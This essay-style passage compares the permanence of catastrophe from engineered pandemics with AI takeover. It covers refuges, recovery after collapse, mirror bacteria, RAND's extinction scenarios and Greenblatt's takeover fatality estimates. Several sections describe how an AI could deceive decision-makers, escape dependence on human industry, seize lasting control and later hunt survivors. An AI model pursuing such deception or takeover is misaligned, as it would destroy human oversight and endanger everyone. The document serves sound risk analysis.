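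Many other people would be hard to infect, Beckstead (2015) found in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, which considers whether anyone should build special refuges. By 1986 Switzerland had blast shelters for over 85% of its citizens. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples know how to live without industry.

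Most of these would survive a short emergency better than a long one. The Swiss shelters held four and a half months of food, and submarines eventually have to surface. Submarine crews were also almost entirely male when Beckstead wrote, which would limit their ability to repopulate the planet. The uncontacted peoples could hold out indefinitely, but they lack resistance to many common diseases, so they are safe only while nobody brings one in. Beckstead still thought that infecting all of them would take a special effort, and that effort requires an attacker who goes looking for survivors.

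Isolation helps much less against AI takeover than against disease. Beckstead grouped runaway AI with alien invasion as a powerful hostile force that would have little trouble destroying people in hiding. Any survivors it overlooked would still be disempowered, so the hiding places that make extinction by disease unlikely do little to make a takeover less permanent.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

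A blogger at the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) thought that for every global risk except possibly advanced AI, extinction was much less likely than a lesser catastrophe. He guessed that civilisation would probably recover from a lesser one, but he wasn't sure. Luisa Rodriguez, who was researching collapse for the Forethought Foundation, examined the question in more detail. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), she asked whether the survivors of each of three catastrophes would die out within about a generation.

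| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

Her first case is closest to a pandemic. If food, water and power systems failed, she expected survivors to live on stored goods for one to ten years while they learned to farm, and tens of millions to survive indefinitely after that. She estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

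The number of people needed to restart a population is even smaller. Rodriguez used a range of 100 to 1,000 and noted that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Falling below the minimum makes inherited disease more common but doesn't guarantee extinction.

Much of her optimism comes from survivors being scattered. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies is

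0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,000

If the same 8 million people were in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 45%. Rodriguez finds 99% implausible for groups that large.

This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that each group survives or dies independently of the others, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were a 5% chance that some common cause would kill every group, the 1 in 3,000 would become a little over 5%. A disease that persisted everywhere could be such a cause, unlike droughts and local wars. It might also keep groups apart, and she worried that people who feared infection would avoid strangers until their own group was too small to last.

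The main objection is that modern societies depend on one another far more than earlier ones did. Societies have recovered from pandemics that killed half their people, but most people in those societies were farmers who could feed themselves. A modern city depends on power, fuel and food from elsewhere, and *Extinction of the human species* cites the astronomer Martin Rees on how quickly cities would become uninhabitable if supplies stopped. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook on rebuilding civilisation and helped supervise Rodriguez's research, thought that losing 50% of the population or less would probably cause collapse. Several academics in a Princeton group on global systemic risk agreed. One expert told Rodriguez that the economy might fail once 40% of people were dead or not working, but Rodriguez couldn't find a written source for this.

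Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that critical systems would fail everywhere at once with 4 billion people still alive. The disagreement is about whether civilisation would collapse. The critics could be right about that and still be wrong about recovery, because even a fragile society can leave behind what its successors need. Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, who would be much better placed than the European explorers she describes, who starved in places where local people lived well.

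Recent work on collapse gives more weight to a society's condition before the shock. According to El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher and author of *Goliath's Curse*, argues that concentrated wealth, arms races and surveillance make societies fragile. If he is right, k depends on the society as well as the disease, and the same epidemic could be more dangerous in 2040 than in 2020.

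### How long recovery might take

Survivors who lost both farming and industry would have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez was confident that they would redevelop farming. Farming began independently in several regions once the climate settled after the last ice age, whereas industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain.

The industrial revolution began independently only once, which makes it hard to tell how likely it was. Perhaps Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. But ideas and goods travelled so widely by then that a second, independent industrial revolution had no time to happen. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song China came close. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who takes the opposite view that without certain European cultural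 practices a technologically advanced society might never have arisen anywhere. On Mokyr's view, it would matter a great deal who survived, because uncontacted peoples could save humanity from extinction without ever rebuilding an industrial civilisation.

Survivors would have books, tools, scrap metal and machines to take apart, all of which early humans lacked, but fewer easily reached natural resources. The philosopher William MacAskill, who advised Rodriguez, worries in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that burning the accessible coal now would make it harder to industrialise a second time.

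Rodriguez's best guess was that recovery would take between 100 and 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was between 1,000 and 33,000. She then estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct before recovering. At a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, that chance is about 0.01% over 100 years and a little over 3% over 30,000 years. She therefore put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

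Those odds are too high, as she has said herself, and she thinks parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. The calculation accounts for natural disasters that strike before a society recovers, but not for a society that survives without recovering. Her biggest later worry was extreme climate change, which could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

Even so, collapse would make lone-attacker epidemics the larger permanent risk only if it raised k above the break-even value of 12%. At a 3% chance of never recovering, k from this route would be 3% even if every one of Righetti's epidemics brought down civilisation. If a third of collapses were permanent, more than a third of the epidemics would still have to cause a worldwide collapse, and Covid-19, which was larger than nearly all of them, did not come close to causing one. Uncertainty about recovery therefore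 matters mainly for epidemics far larger than those in his central estimate.

### Several disasters at once

An epidemic could bring down civilisation without killing most people directly. Gopal and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Extinction of the human species*, describe two ways this might happen. In a "wildfire" pandemic, the disease disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement. In a "stealth" pandemic, an infection spreads to most of humanity before it causes symptoms. They think both would most likely involve a human-modified pathogen, released deliberately or by accident.

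In the wildfire scenario, collapse depends on how many essential workers stay at their posts, so protective equipment and stockpiles could prevent it even if many people still fell ill. The stealth scenario is harder to defend against because countries won't know to close their borders before they detect the threat, so Iceland and New Zealand might be no safer than anywhere else. The collapse that ends either scenario need not be permanent.

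*Extinction of the human species* finds no credible account of a natural pandemic causing extinction by itself, and suggests that disease is more plausible as one cause among several. Some of the great extinctions seem to have had several causes. For example, the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck a planet already under stress from enormous volcanic eruptions. But the review considers human extinction very hard to bring about, even through several threats in combination.

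Beckstead left combinations of disasters out of his analysis because, if disasters are independent, two at once are extremely unlikely. He mentions a published scenario in which an asteroid strikes after an engineered pandemic. The chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre across hitting the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000, and biorisk experts put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 3%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 1 in 4 million, and the chance of both happening close together is lower.

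Nuclear war and pandemics can each cause the other. A government might blame a rival for an outbreak and retaliate, or a country at war might use biological weapons while the fighting destroys the hospitals that would have treated the victims. Suppose a pandemic and a nuclear war each have a 1% chance in some decade. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. If a pandemic raises the chance of war to 20%, the chance of both is 0.2%, twenty times as high.

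A second disaster can also undo the protection against the first. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, think that some southern islands could survive a nuclear winter and help to restart civilisation. Those islands would be least useful if they were also closed to outsiders to keep out a disease. The published estimates of k for disease mostly leave such cases out, and including them would raise k by an unknown amount. Combined disasters would also raise the risk from takeover, since a world recovering from a plague or a war would be less able to resist AI systems seeking power.

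### What past survival can show

Humanity has recovered from every epidemic so far, but this record is weaker evidence about the largest epidemics than about smaller ones. 80,000 Hours lists four of the worst pandemics in recorded history. If each had carried a 12% chance of a permanent outcome, humanity would have avoided such an outcome in all four about 60% of the time. Even at 50% each, it would have done so about 6% of the time. The many smaller epidemics leave little doubt that k is close to zero for an ordinary natural epidemic.

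The record has another defect, which is that nobody would be around to study a history in which humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much this matters. If the chance of extinction each year is μ, the probability of surviving t years is approximately

e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Assuming the same one-in-ten chance for the genus *Homo*, which began about 2 million years ago, gives the yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 that Rodriguez used.

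They then allowed for the fact that only survivors can make the calculation. In their simplest model, where early humans become able to study their own past at a random time, this correction weakens the strictest bound by a factor of only about 1.2. If extinction had been very likely each year, the rare humans who became scientists before dying out would mostly have done so early and would see a short history behind them, whereas ours is long.

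The argument fails if intelligence of that kind always needs nearly 200,000 years to develop, because every observer would then see a long history, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some human communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread, so the timing can't have been fixed.

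Their bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Natural disease may not qualify, since travel now carries infections to places they could not have reached before. But the bound still implies that modern conditions must have raised the old risk at least 14-fold for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction, or at least 870-fold if the tightest bound is right.

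There is no such limit for engineered disease, because our ancestors never faced it. The record is still somewhat relevant, since a designed virus would have to cross the same oceans and infect the same scattered people as a natural one. It is much less relevant to an organism that didn't need to spread from person to person.

### Mirror bacteria

The strongest candidate for an exception is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each key molecule. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues, including Nobel laureates and scientists who had been working towards such bacteria, warned in *Science* against creating them.

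A group that included the microbiologist David Relman argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop mirror bacteria, and that few natural predators would eat them. Relman describes the result in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* as "an ongoing risk of fatal infection", with widespread extinctions and major changes to food chains.

If they are right, most of the reassuring evidence about disease would not apply. Mirror bacteria could live in soil and water, so they would not die out when people stopped meeting one another, and killing a host quickly would do little to limit their spread. Closed borders might only delay them. They could also attack crops, and the danger would remain for survivors who hoped to return to farming after a few years. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that even a small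 initial population could spread widely and do irreversible damage, which sets mirror bacteria apart from an ordinary pandemic.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. At a US National Academies workshop, whose proceedings came out in 2026, individual speakers said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism that could reproduce, that much about mirror biology was uncertain, and that research was needed to narrow the gap between experts' assessments of the risk. The proceedings record no consensus. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the World Health Organization called catastrophic harm plausible but noted that no self-replicating mirror organism exists.

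There is much more agreement about what to do. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" opposes creating mirror life. Several American funders have ruled out paying for it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. These positions don't depend on a high probability of disaster. The benefits of a complete mirror organism look small, and scientists can study individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines, without building one.

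Timing matters as much as severity for the comparison with takeover. RAND reports that experts expect mirror life to become possible within the next few decades, while 80,000 Hours says it might take less than a decade. Righetti modelled only viruses, so his 1% a year can't be used as the probability that someone releases mirror bacteria. The continuation probability for mirror bacteria could be far above 12%, but it would have to be multiplied by the chance that someone creates them and the chance that they then escape or are released. Nobody has a well-supported estimate of either chance.

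## Scenario studies of how everyone could be killed

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

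### RAND's three scenarios

The first scenario was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers considered three ways AI might start one. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could break into the control systems. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too scattered for anyone to target them all. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would throw up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

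The second scenario was disease. The researchers couldn't tell whether AI was likely to cause extinction this way, but couldn't rule it out. They thought designed pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to reach them separately.

Vermeer calculates that a disease that kills 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, which in effect assumes that everyone catches it. If a disease killed everyone it infected but 1% of people never caught it, 80 million would survive, a hundred times as many. When a disease is that deadly, the number of survivors depends mainly on how many people it fails to reach. It would have to miss or spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million to bring humanity below 5,000 people, the threshold for extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

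The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, or deliberately overheating the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer thinks that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere fit for people to live. RAND's report called this a "true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis. Of the scenarios studied, this one could most clearly kill everyone, but AI's role in it is the least obvious. An AI would have to run an enormous manufacturing operation without anyone stopping it, and the researchers said they weren't sure what AI would contribute.

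An attacker might also combine methods. The Sociable quotes the researchers as saying that a disease would not need to be so deadly if someone used nuclear weapons against the places it had spared. They add that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both points raise the continuation probability, k, but the first requires an attacker who can still act after the outbreak, while the second requires only a natural disaster.

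For all three methods, RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible unless someone intended it. An AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The researchers expected an AI that lacked any of these to fail. Vermeer still thinks someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

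RAND gives good reason to think that the three methods it studied wouldn't kill everyone unintentionally, but that leaves open whether something else could. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which nobody sets out to kill humanity. Robots win legal rights, take over most work and come to outnumber human voters. Farming then shrinks because solar panels bring in more money than crops, and most of the remaining people starve. This is a story with no probability attached, but it involves none of RAND's three methods.

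### How a danger reaches the last survivors

In the formula p = c × g × e, e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues group dangers by how they could turn such a catastrophe into extinction.

| Class | How humanity ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | The danger is everywhere that people could be | A deadly burst of gamma rays |
| Vector | People carry the danger wherever they go | A pandemic |
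| Agency | Someone deliberately tries to reach everyone | A hostile AI |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | A long winter after an asteroid strike |
| Capability | Society permanently loses an ability it needs to survive | A collapse without recovery, then another disaster |

"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" puts a pandemic released by terrorists in the vector class, because the pathogen would have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples with nobody steering it. It puts an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals in the agency class, because the AI could work out in advance where survivors would go and respond to whatever they did to stay alive.

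Suppose that a pandemic has left 100 isolated groups alive, and that the virus has a 90% chance of eventually reaching and killing each group, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 die is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.003%, or about 1 in 38,000

Now suppose that someone is directing the same virus. They check on each group and, if anyone is still alive, try once more with the same 90% chance of killing everyone in it. Each group now has a 99% chance of dying, and the chance that all of them die is 37%. A third attempt raises the chance that all of them die to 90%.

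The virus is the same in all these cases, but k ranges from almost zero to very high. k therefore depends on who uses the weapon and what they can still do afterwards, as well as on the weapon itself.

(The example is kind to the attacker. Survivors of a first attempt would probably be more careful, so the second might have much worse odds.)

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say explicitly that the actors in the agency class could be human. A misuse chain could therefore end the same way as a takeover chain if the attackers wanted to hunt down survivors and could.

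### People who have wanted humanity gone

Some people have wanted to exterminate humanity, and Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the 8 billion people alive want to now. They are somewhat reassured that a lone individual would struggle to do it. A group would have a better chance, but nearly all its members would have to share the motive, and few ideologies lead people to want that.

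Even the groups these studies describe wanted different endpoints. The cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to start an apocalyptic war from which its leader would emerge as a new Christ. This partly supports Thorstad's denial that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, since many believers in an apocalypse expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The Gaia Liberation Front more clearly wanted no survivors, since its manifesto described humankind as a "cancer" on the planet. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to end civilisation but not necessarily the species.

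Intent is thus not unique to AI, so RAND's first requirement does less to separate the two chains than the other three do. To pursue survivors, a human group would have to live through its own epidemic and keep its transport, supplies and communications working while society collapsed. A group like RISE would have prepared to survive, but it wanted some people to live. Members of a group that wanted nobody to live would have to stay alive and organised long enough to find and kill everyone else, and then kill themselves. Without that organisation, the attackers can only release the disease and hope it kills everyone, so in practice their attack is a vector risk whatever they intended.

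Critch and Tsimerman do not address this difficulty. They classify scenarios by who, if anyone, intended the killing (states, institutions, individuals or AI itself), and every scenario ends with the death of all or almost all humans. This avoids comparing a takeover with a mere epidemic. But in the scenario about individuals, terrorists rehearse in simulated worlds until they have solved every problem, and then most or all people die. They never explain how the attackers reach the last survivors, which is the step that k is supposed to measure. "Almost all" is also a loose threshold, since a world with 800,000 survivors might meet it.

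Better robots could turn human attackers into agents in the full sense. RAND's researchers thought that an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. A human group could use the same robots to look for survivors, but Righetti's lone attackers have no such robots. The value of k for misuse could therefore rise over time even if diseases became no deadlier, though anyone controlling that many robots would be much closer to a state than to a lone attacker.

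Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the chance of terrorists ending humanity to be extremely low in the near to medium term. Their judgement is broader than RAND's because it covers a global collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. They also describe indirect routes to these outcomes that don't require the attackers to want them. After a deadly biological attack, governments might restrict research so tightly that scientists can't cope with a worse natural pandemic. A government might also send a superintelligent AI after the terrorists and hastily remove its safeguards, and the AI might then become the threat.

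That last case belongs to both chains because the attack is misuse and the permanent outcome is a takeover. Anyone who includes it in both k and the probability of takeover will count it twice.

### AI that depends on people

An AI that tried to kill everyone too soon might itself stop running. Power stations, chip factories and data centres need people to run them, and RAND's researchers thought that the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI could not then pursue the communities that had isolated themselves.

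*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. In its model, shocks keep damaging AI systems, which have to be restored. If only people can restore them, AI systems that harm people gradually decline, the harm lessens, and the human population doesn't fall to zero. If the AI systems disappear, the human population goes back to growing as it would have without them. If AI can restore itself, however, AI systems may keep growing even as the human population declines, and that decline can reinforce itself.

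In this model, people are protected because AI systems would break down before they could kill everyone they depend on, whether or not they understood that dependence. An AI that foresaw the problem would have a reason not to attack yet. One that didn't might kill billions of people and then stop working, which would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors would be free of the AI and might rebuild.

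*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that AI's dependence on resources under human control can also end gradually. Its example is machine industry on Mars, which would at first need supplies from Earth but would make more and more of what it used over decades to a century. An AI with such an industry could escape human interference without first dominating the Earth, so growing independence might remove part of its motive for an attack as well as the main practical obstacle to one.

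For now, dependence limits an AI much as it limits a human group, because neither can easily keep going after destroying the society that supplies it. But an AI might be able to wait until it no longer needed that society. A small terrorist group has less reason to wait, since it would still need food, fuel and spare parts decades later.

### Killing after control

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, centers on the argument that an AI could take control first and kill people later, by any means and over any length of time. Conquest can require few deaths, as the reply's Rotterdam example showed. In a comment below the piece, its defender adds that an AI in control would have no reason to hurry and could order some people to kill others, as human regimes have done in genocides.

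If this is right, taking control first changes what RAND's four requirements demand.

| Requirement | Lone attacker with a virus | AI before it has control | AI in lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim of killing everyone | Rare, but some people have had it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Control of physical systems | Only what the attacker can make or steal | Needs human helpers or capable robots | Already has it |
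| Persuasion or deception | Needed until the release | Needed until nobody can stop it | Much less important |
| Carrying on without other people | Very hard | Hard while it depends on human industry | Can build its own industry first |

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, two AI systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots, and win a war with help from people who side with them. The systems keep the survivors comfortable while quietly building an economy that needs no human labour. Once that economy is built, they kill everyone who is left. The survivors don't expect this because they no longer have the power to investigate what the machines are doing.

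Extinction could come long after an AI takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away but extinction 10 to 20. He expected people to lose control through economic competition or AI's psychological hold over them, so on his view the takeover itself might kill nobody.

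Readers of the Observatory's reply raised two fair objections. One wanted a concrete example of how an AI would kill everyone, whereas the reply mostly gives general reasons why a ruler could do so. Another complained that the reply changes the question, because RAND chose to study techniques of extinction and never claimed to have examined loss of control. Neither objection undermines the point about sequence. RAND showed that killing everyone is very hard for an attacker whom people are still resisting, but the reply is about an AI they can no longer resist.

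The reply also has a gap, which the first row of the table lists. Control would give an AI the opportunity to kill everyone, but not a reason to do so. The Observatory says only that such an AI could bring about extinction "if desired".

For the comparison with misuse, whether the killing comes before or after the AI gains control matters more than the method. Every obstacle that RAND found lowers k for an attacker with a virus. But a permanent takeover is an existential catastrophe even if no killing follows, so the same obstacles lower the risk from takeover only to the extent that the AI has to kill people on a huge scale to gain control.

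Disagreements like this one are mostly about how events would unfold. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and much less in their values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether people could recover from AI's failures.

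Koçak and colleagues also found that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left out about a third of the premises about cause and effect, compared with less than a tenth of those about current facts. The step from "very many people die" to "humanity never recovers" is a premise about cause and effect, the kind that speakers often leave out.

### Where recent models end each chain

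Written models can leave out the same step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six dangers from their source to the final harm. Three of them are relevant to this comparison.

| Danger | Event | Final consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Someone releases a weapon | Mass injury and loss of lives |
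| Sudden loss of control | AI makes biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |

The first two rows involve the same type of weapon but end very differently. Part of the difference may be justified, because a superintelligent AI with drones could look for survivors in a way that a person with a virus could not, but Chin doesn't make that argument. The extinction ending comes from a fictional scenario by another writer, and Chin remarks that arguments for sudden loss of control usually leave out the physical steps.

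Chin's historical parallels don't support the different endings either. For misuse, the parallel is the anthrax letters of 2001. For sudden loss of control, it is the 1973 coup in Chile, which ended 46 years of democracy and led to 17 years of military rule. For gradual loss of control, it is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when nearly $1 trillion in value vanished and prices rebounded within half an hour. These cases are evidence about how a disaster starts, but not about whether it would be permanent.

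Chin acknowledges that each pathway is one example among many and that the models assign neither probabilities nor severities. The models don't need matching endpoints to help find places where a safeguard might break a chain. But the different endpoints would mislead a reader who took the last column as a ranking and concluded that misuse kills many people while loss of control kills everyone.

News coverage can err in the opposite direction. Axios answered the question of how AI would "kill us all" with two broad paths, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. This gives misuse the same ending as takeover without explaining the steps that would lead there.

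Sienicki and Sienicki avoid both mistakes by applying the same three permanent outcomes to every pathway, whether it begins with misuse, misaligned AI or careless organisations. They insist that global disruption doesn't imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse doesn't imply extinction. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would need another mechanism to kill the survivors, and anyone who claims that extinction would follow has to identify that mechanism. The drones in Chin's second row are at least a candidate, while the first row would need such a mechanism before anyone could extend it to extinction.

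## Disempowerment as an endpoint, by AI or by people

Anyone who claims that an epidemic would have a permanent outcome has to explain why the survivors would never recover. Anyone who makes the case for AI takeover similarly has to explain why disempowerment would be permanent, and Carlsmith spends surprisingly little of his report on this. He includes the word "permanently" in premise 5, which he puts at 40%. He gives 95% to premise 6, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and comments, "I haven't thought about this one very much".

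### What "permanently" adds

Premise 5 combines the claim that AI systems gain power over practically all of humanity with the claim that humanity never gets it back. Carlsmith doesn't estimate their probabilities separately. If he thought people had a one-in-five chance of regaining control, his 40% for the premise would imply a 50% chance of losing it. A reader who accepted that 50% but gave people an even chance of recovery would put premise 5 at 25%, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 3.2%.

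The 2070 deadline applies to the loss of control. Permanence depends on what happens afterward, so someone living under AI rule in 2070 could only guess whether it would last. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests a workable test by describing humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future people live in. By that standard, AI rule becomes permanent when people can no longer reset anything important. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly require the loss of any realistic way to restore human influence, so a long period of AI rule with a usable way out doesn't qualify.

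A regime can last a long time much more easily than it can last forever, because lasting forever requires its rulers to keep making themselves more secure. Suppose people have a constant 0.1% chance each year of overthrowing AI rule. The regime then has a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand, so it would eventually fall. But if the yearly chance of overthrow starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the regime has about an 82% chance of never falling.

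Carlsmith gives some reason to think AI systems could disempower people. He considers a compromise in which people share power with misaligned systems because removing them would do too much damage. For example, an AI might have made so many copies of itself that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every computer. He doubts that such a compromise would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power. In open conflict, they might restore themselves from backups, and biological weapons wouldn't affect them. People would have advantages too, since they built the world's infrastructure for their own use.

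AI systems might also fight one another. That could bring down a particular AI regime, but people would regain control only if the winner gave it to them or the fighting left an opening. Human disempowerment could therefore continue through many changes of AI regime. It would help people more if the machines themselves broke down, which is why AI's current dependence on human maintenance matters so much.

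### Whether AI rule would have to be a catastrophe

Carlsmith follows Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Premise 6 is therefore false if AI systems take over and then create a good future.

One argument for optimism about a future controlled by AI is that sufficiently intelligent minds might all discover the same correct values and act on them. Carlsmith rejects it with the example of a system programmed to lose at chess. Making that system more intelligent won't make it try to win, or to reduce poverty, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good". He finds other grounds for optimism harder to assess. AI systems might have strategic reasons to cooperate with weaker parties, or might themselves be conscious and live well. But he thinks it unwise to rely on cooperation from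 systems far more powerful than people, and notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities.

A better argument is that alignment might partly succeed. Tom Davidson makes it in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. If an AI seizes power, its training has clearly failed to make it accept human control. The takeover is weaker evidence that training failed to give it decent values, because accepting control and having decent values are different things to teach. An AI might care about human welfare and seize power to promote it. Davidson thinks such systems could waste large parts of the future and still create a great deal that people would value.

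He also gives a reason to doubt this. Developers now train models partly to be helpful, honest and harmless, but future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward only success. An AI with a strong drive to finish tasks and use resources efficiently might create a future with almost nothing of value to people. Davidson's argument makes 95% look somewhat high, but it depends on training going wrong in one particular way, so it doesn't justify expecting most takeovers to turn out well.

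Premise 6 does not depend on how well people live under AI rule. An AI could keep everyone comfortable and still prevent humanity from achieving almost everything else it might have. Conversely, Ord's definition of "humanity" includes new kinds of moral agents that people create, so a flourishing AI civilisation could preserve some of humanity's potential even if humans had no power in it. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but he objects to AI systems forcing it on people who haven't chosen it.

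Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome even if people survive in material prosperity. On that definition, premise 6 is true automatically, and Carlsmith's total is 5.4%. If a reader instead thinks half of all permanent AI takeovers would lead to good futures, the total is 2.7%, and the break-even value of k for Righetti's epidemics falls from 12% to about 6%.

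### How many people a takeover would kill

People often use "AI takeover" and "everyone dies" interchangeably in public argument, so few estimate them separately. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about 50% of people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he explains how he reached the numbers.

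| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that it causes extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| An active wish to kill people or do something equally bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts and efforts to hold on to power | 5%, if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
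| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk. AI systems with all the power might build so much machinery that they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials. He expects that everyone would die if these systems cared nothing for people and had no outside reason to spare them. But he thinks sparing people would delay the expansion by less than a month, or at least very probably by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach.

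An AI that cared about people only very slightly might accept that delay to save them. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%, because, for instance, an AI might be too impatient to wait or several AI systems might be racing one another. Multiplying 85% by the 80% chance that a slight motive is enough gives roughly a 70% chance that such a motive exists and saves people from the expansion. He then allows for stronger motives, and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, which lowers the chance of very heavy losses from the expansion to 25%.

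Human survival should be only partly reassuring, because an AI could keep people alive with a billionth of its resources and use the rest for goals they would find worthless. It might even destroy the natural world and keep the survivors in a shelter. They would still be disempowered, and Greenblatt expects the future would be much worse than it could have been.

Most of the disagreement is about the 85%. One reader of the notes would go no higher than 10 to 15% for AI systems caring even a little, and gave only about 1% to their learning such concern in training. The reader thought that developers good enough at alignment to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Most of the reader's remaining probability came from trade with aliens who might want humans alive. If this estimate is right, and Greenblatt is right that indifferent AI systems would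 kill everyone, most takeovers lead to extinction. Davidson's distinction between accepting control and having decent values is one answer, since training could give AI systems decent values without making them accept control.

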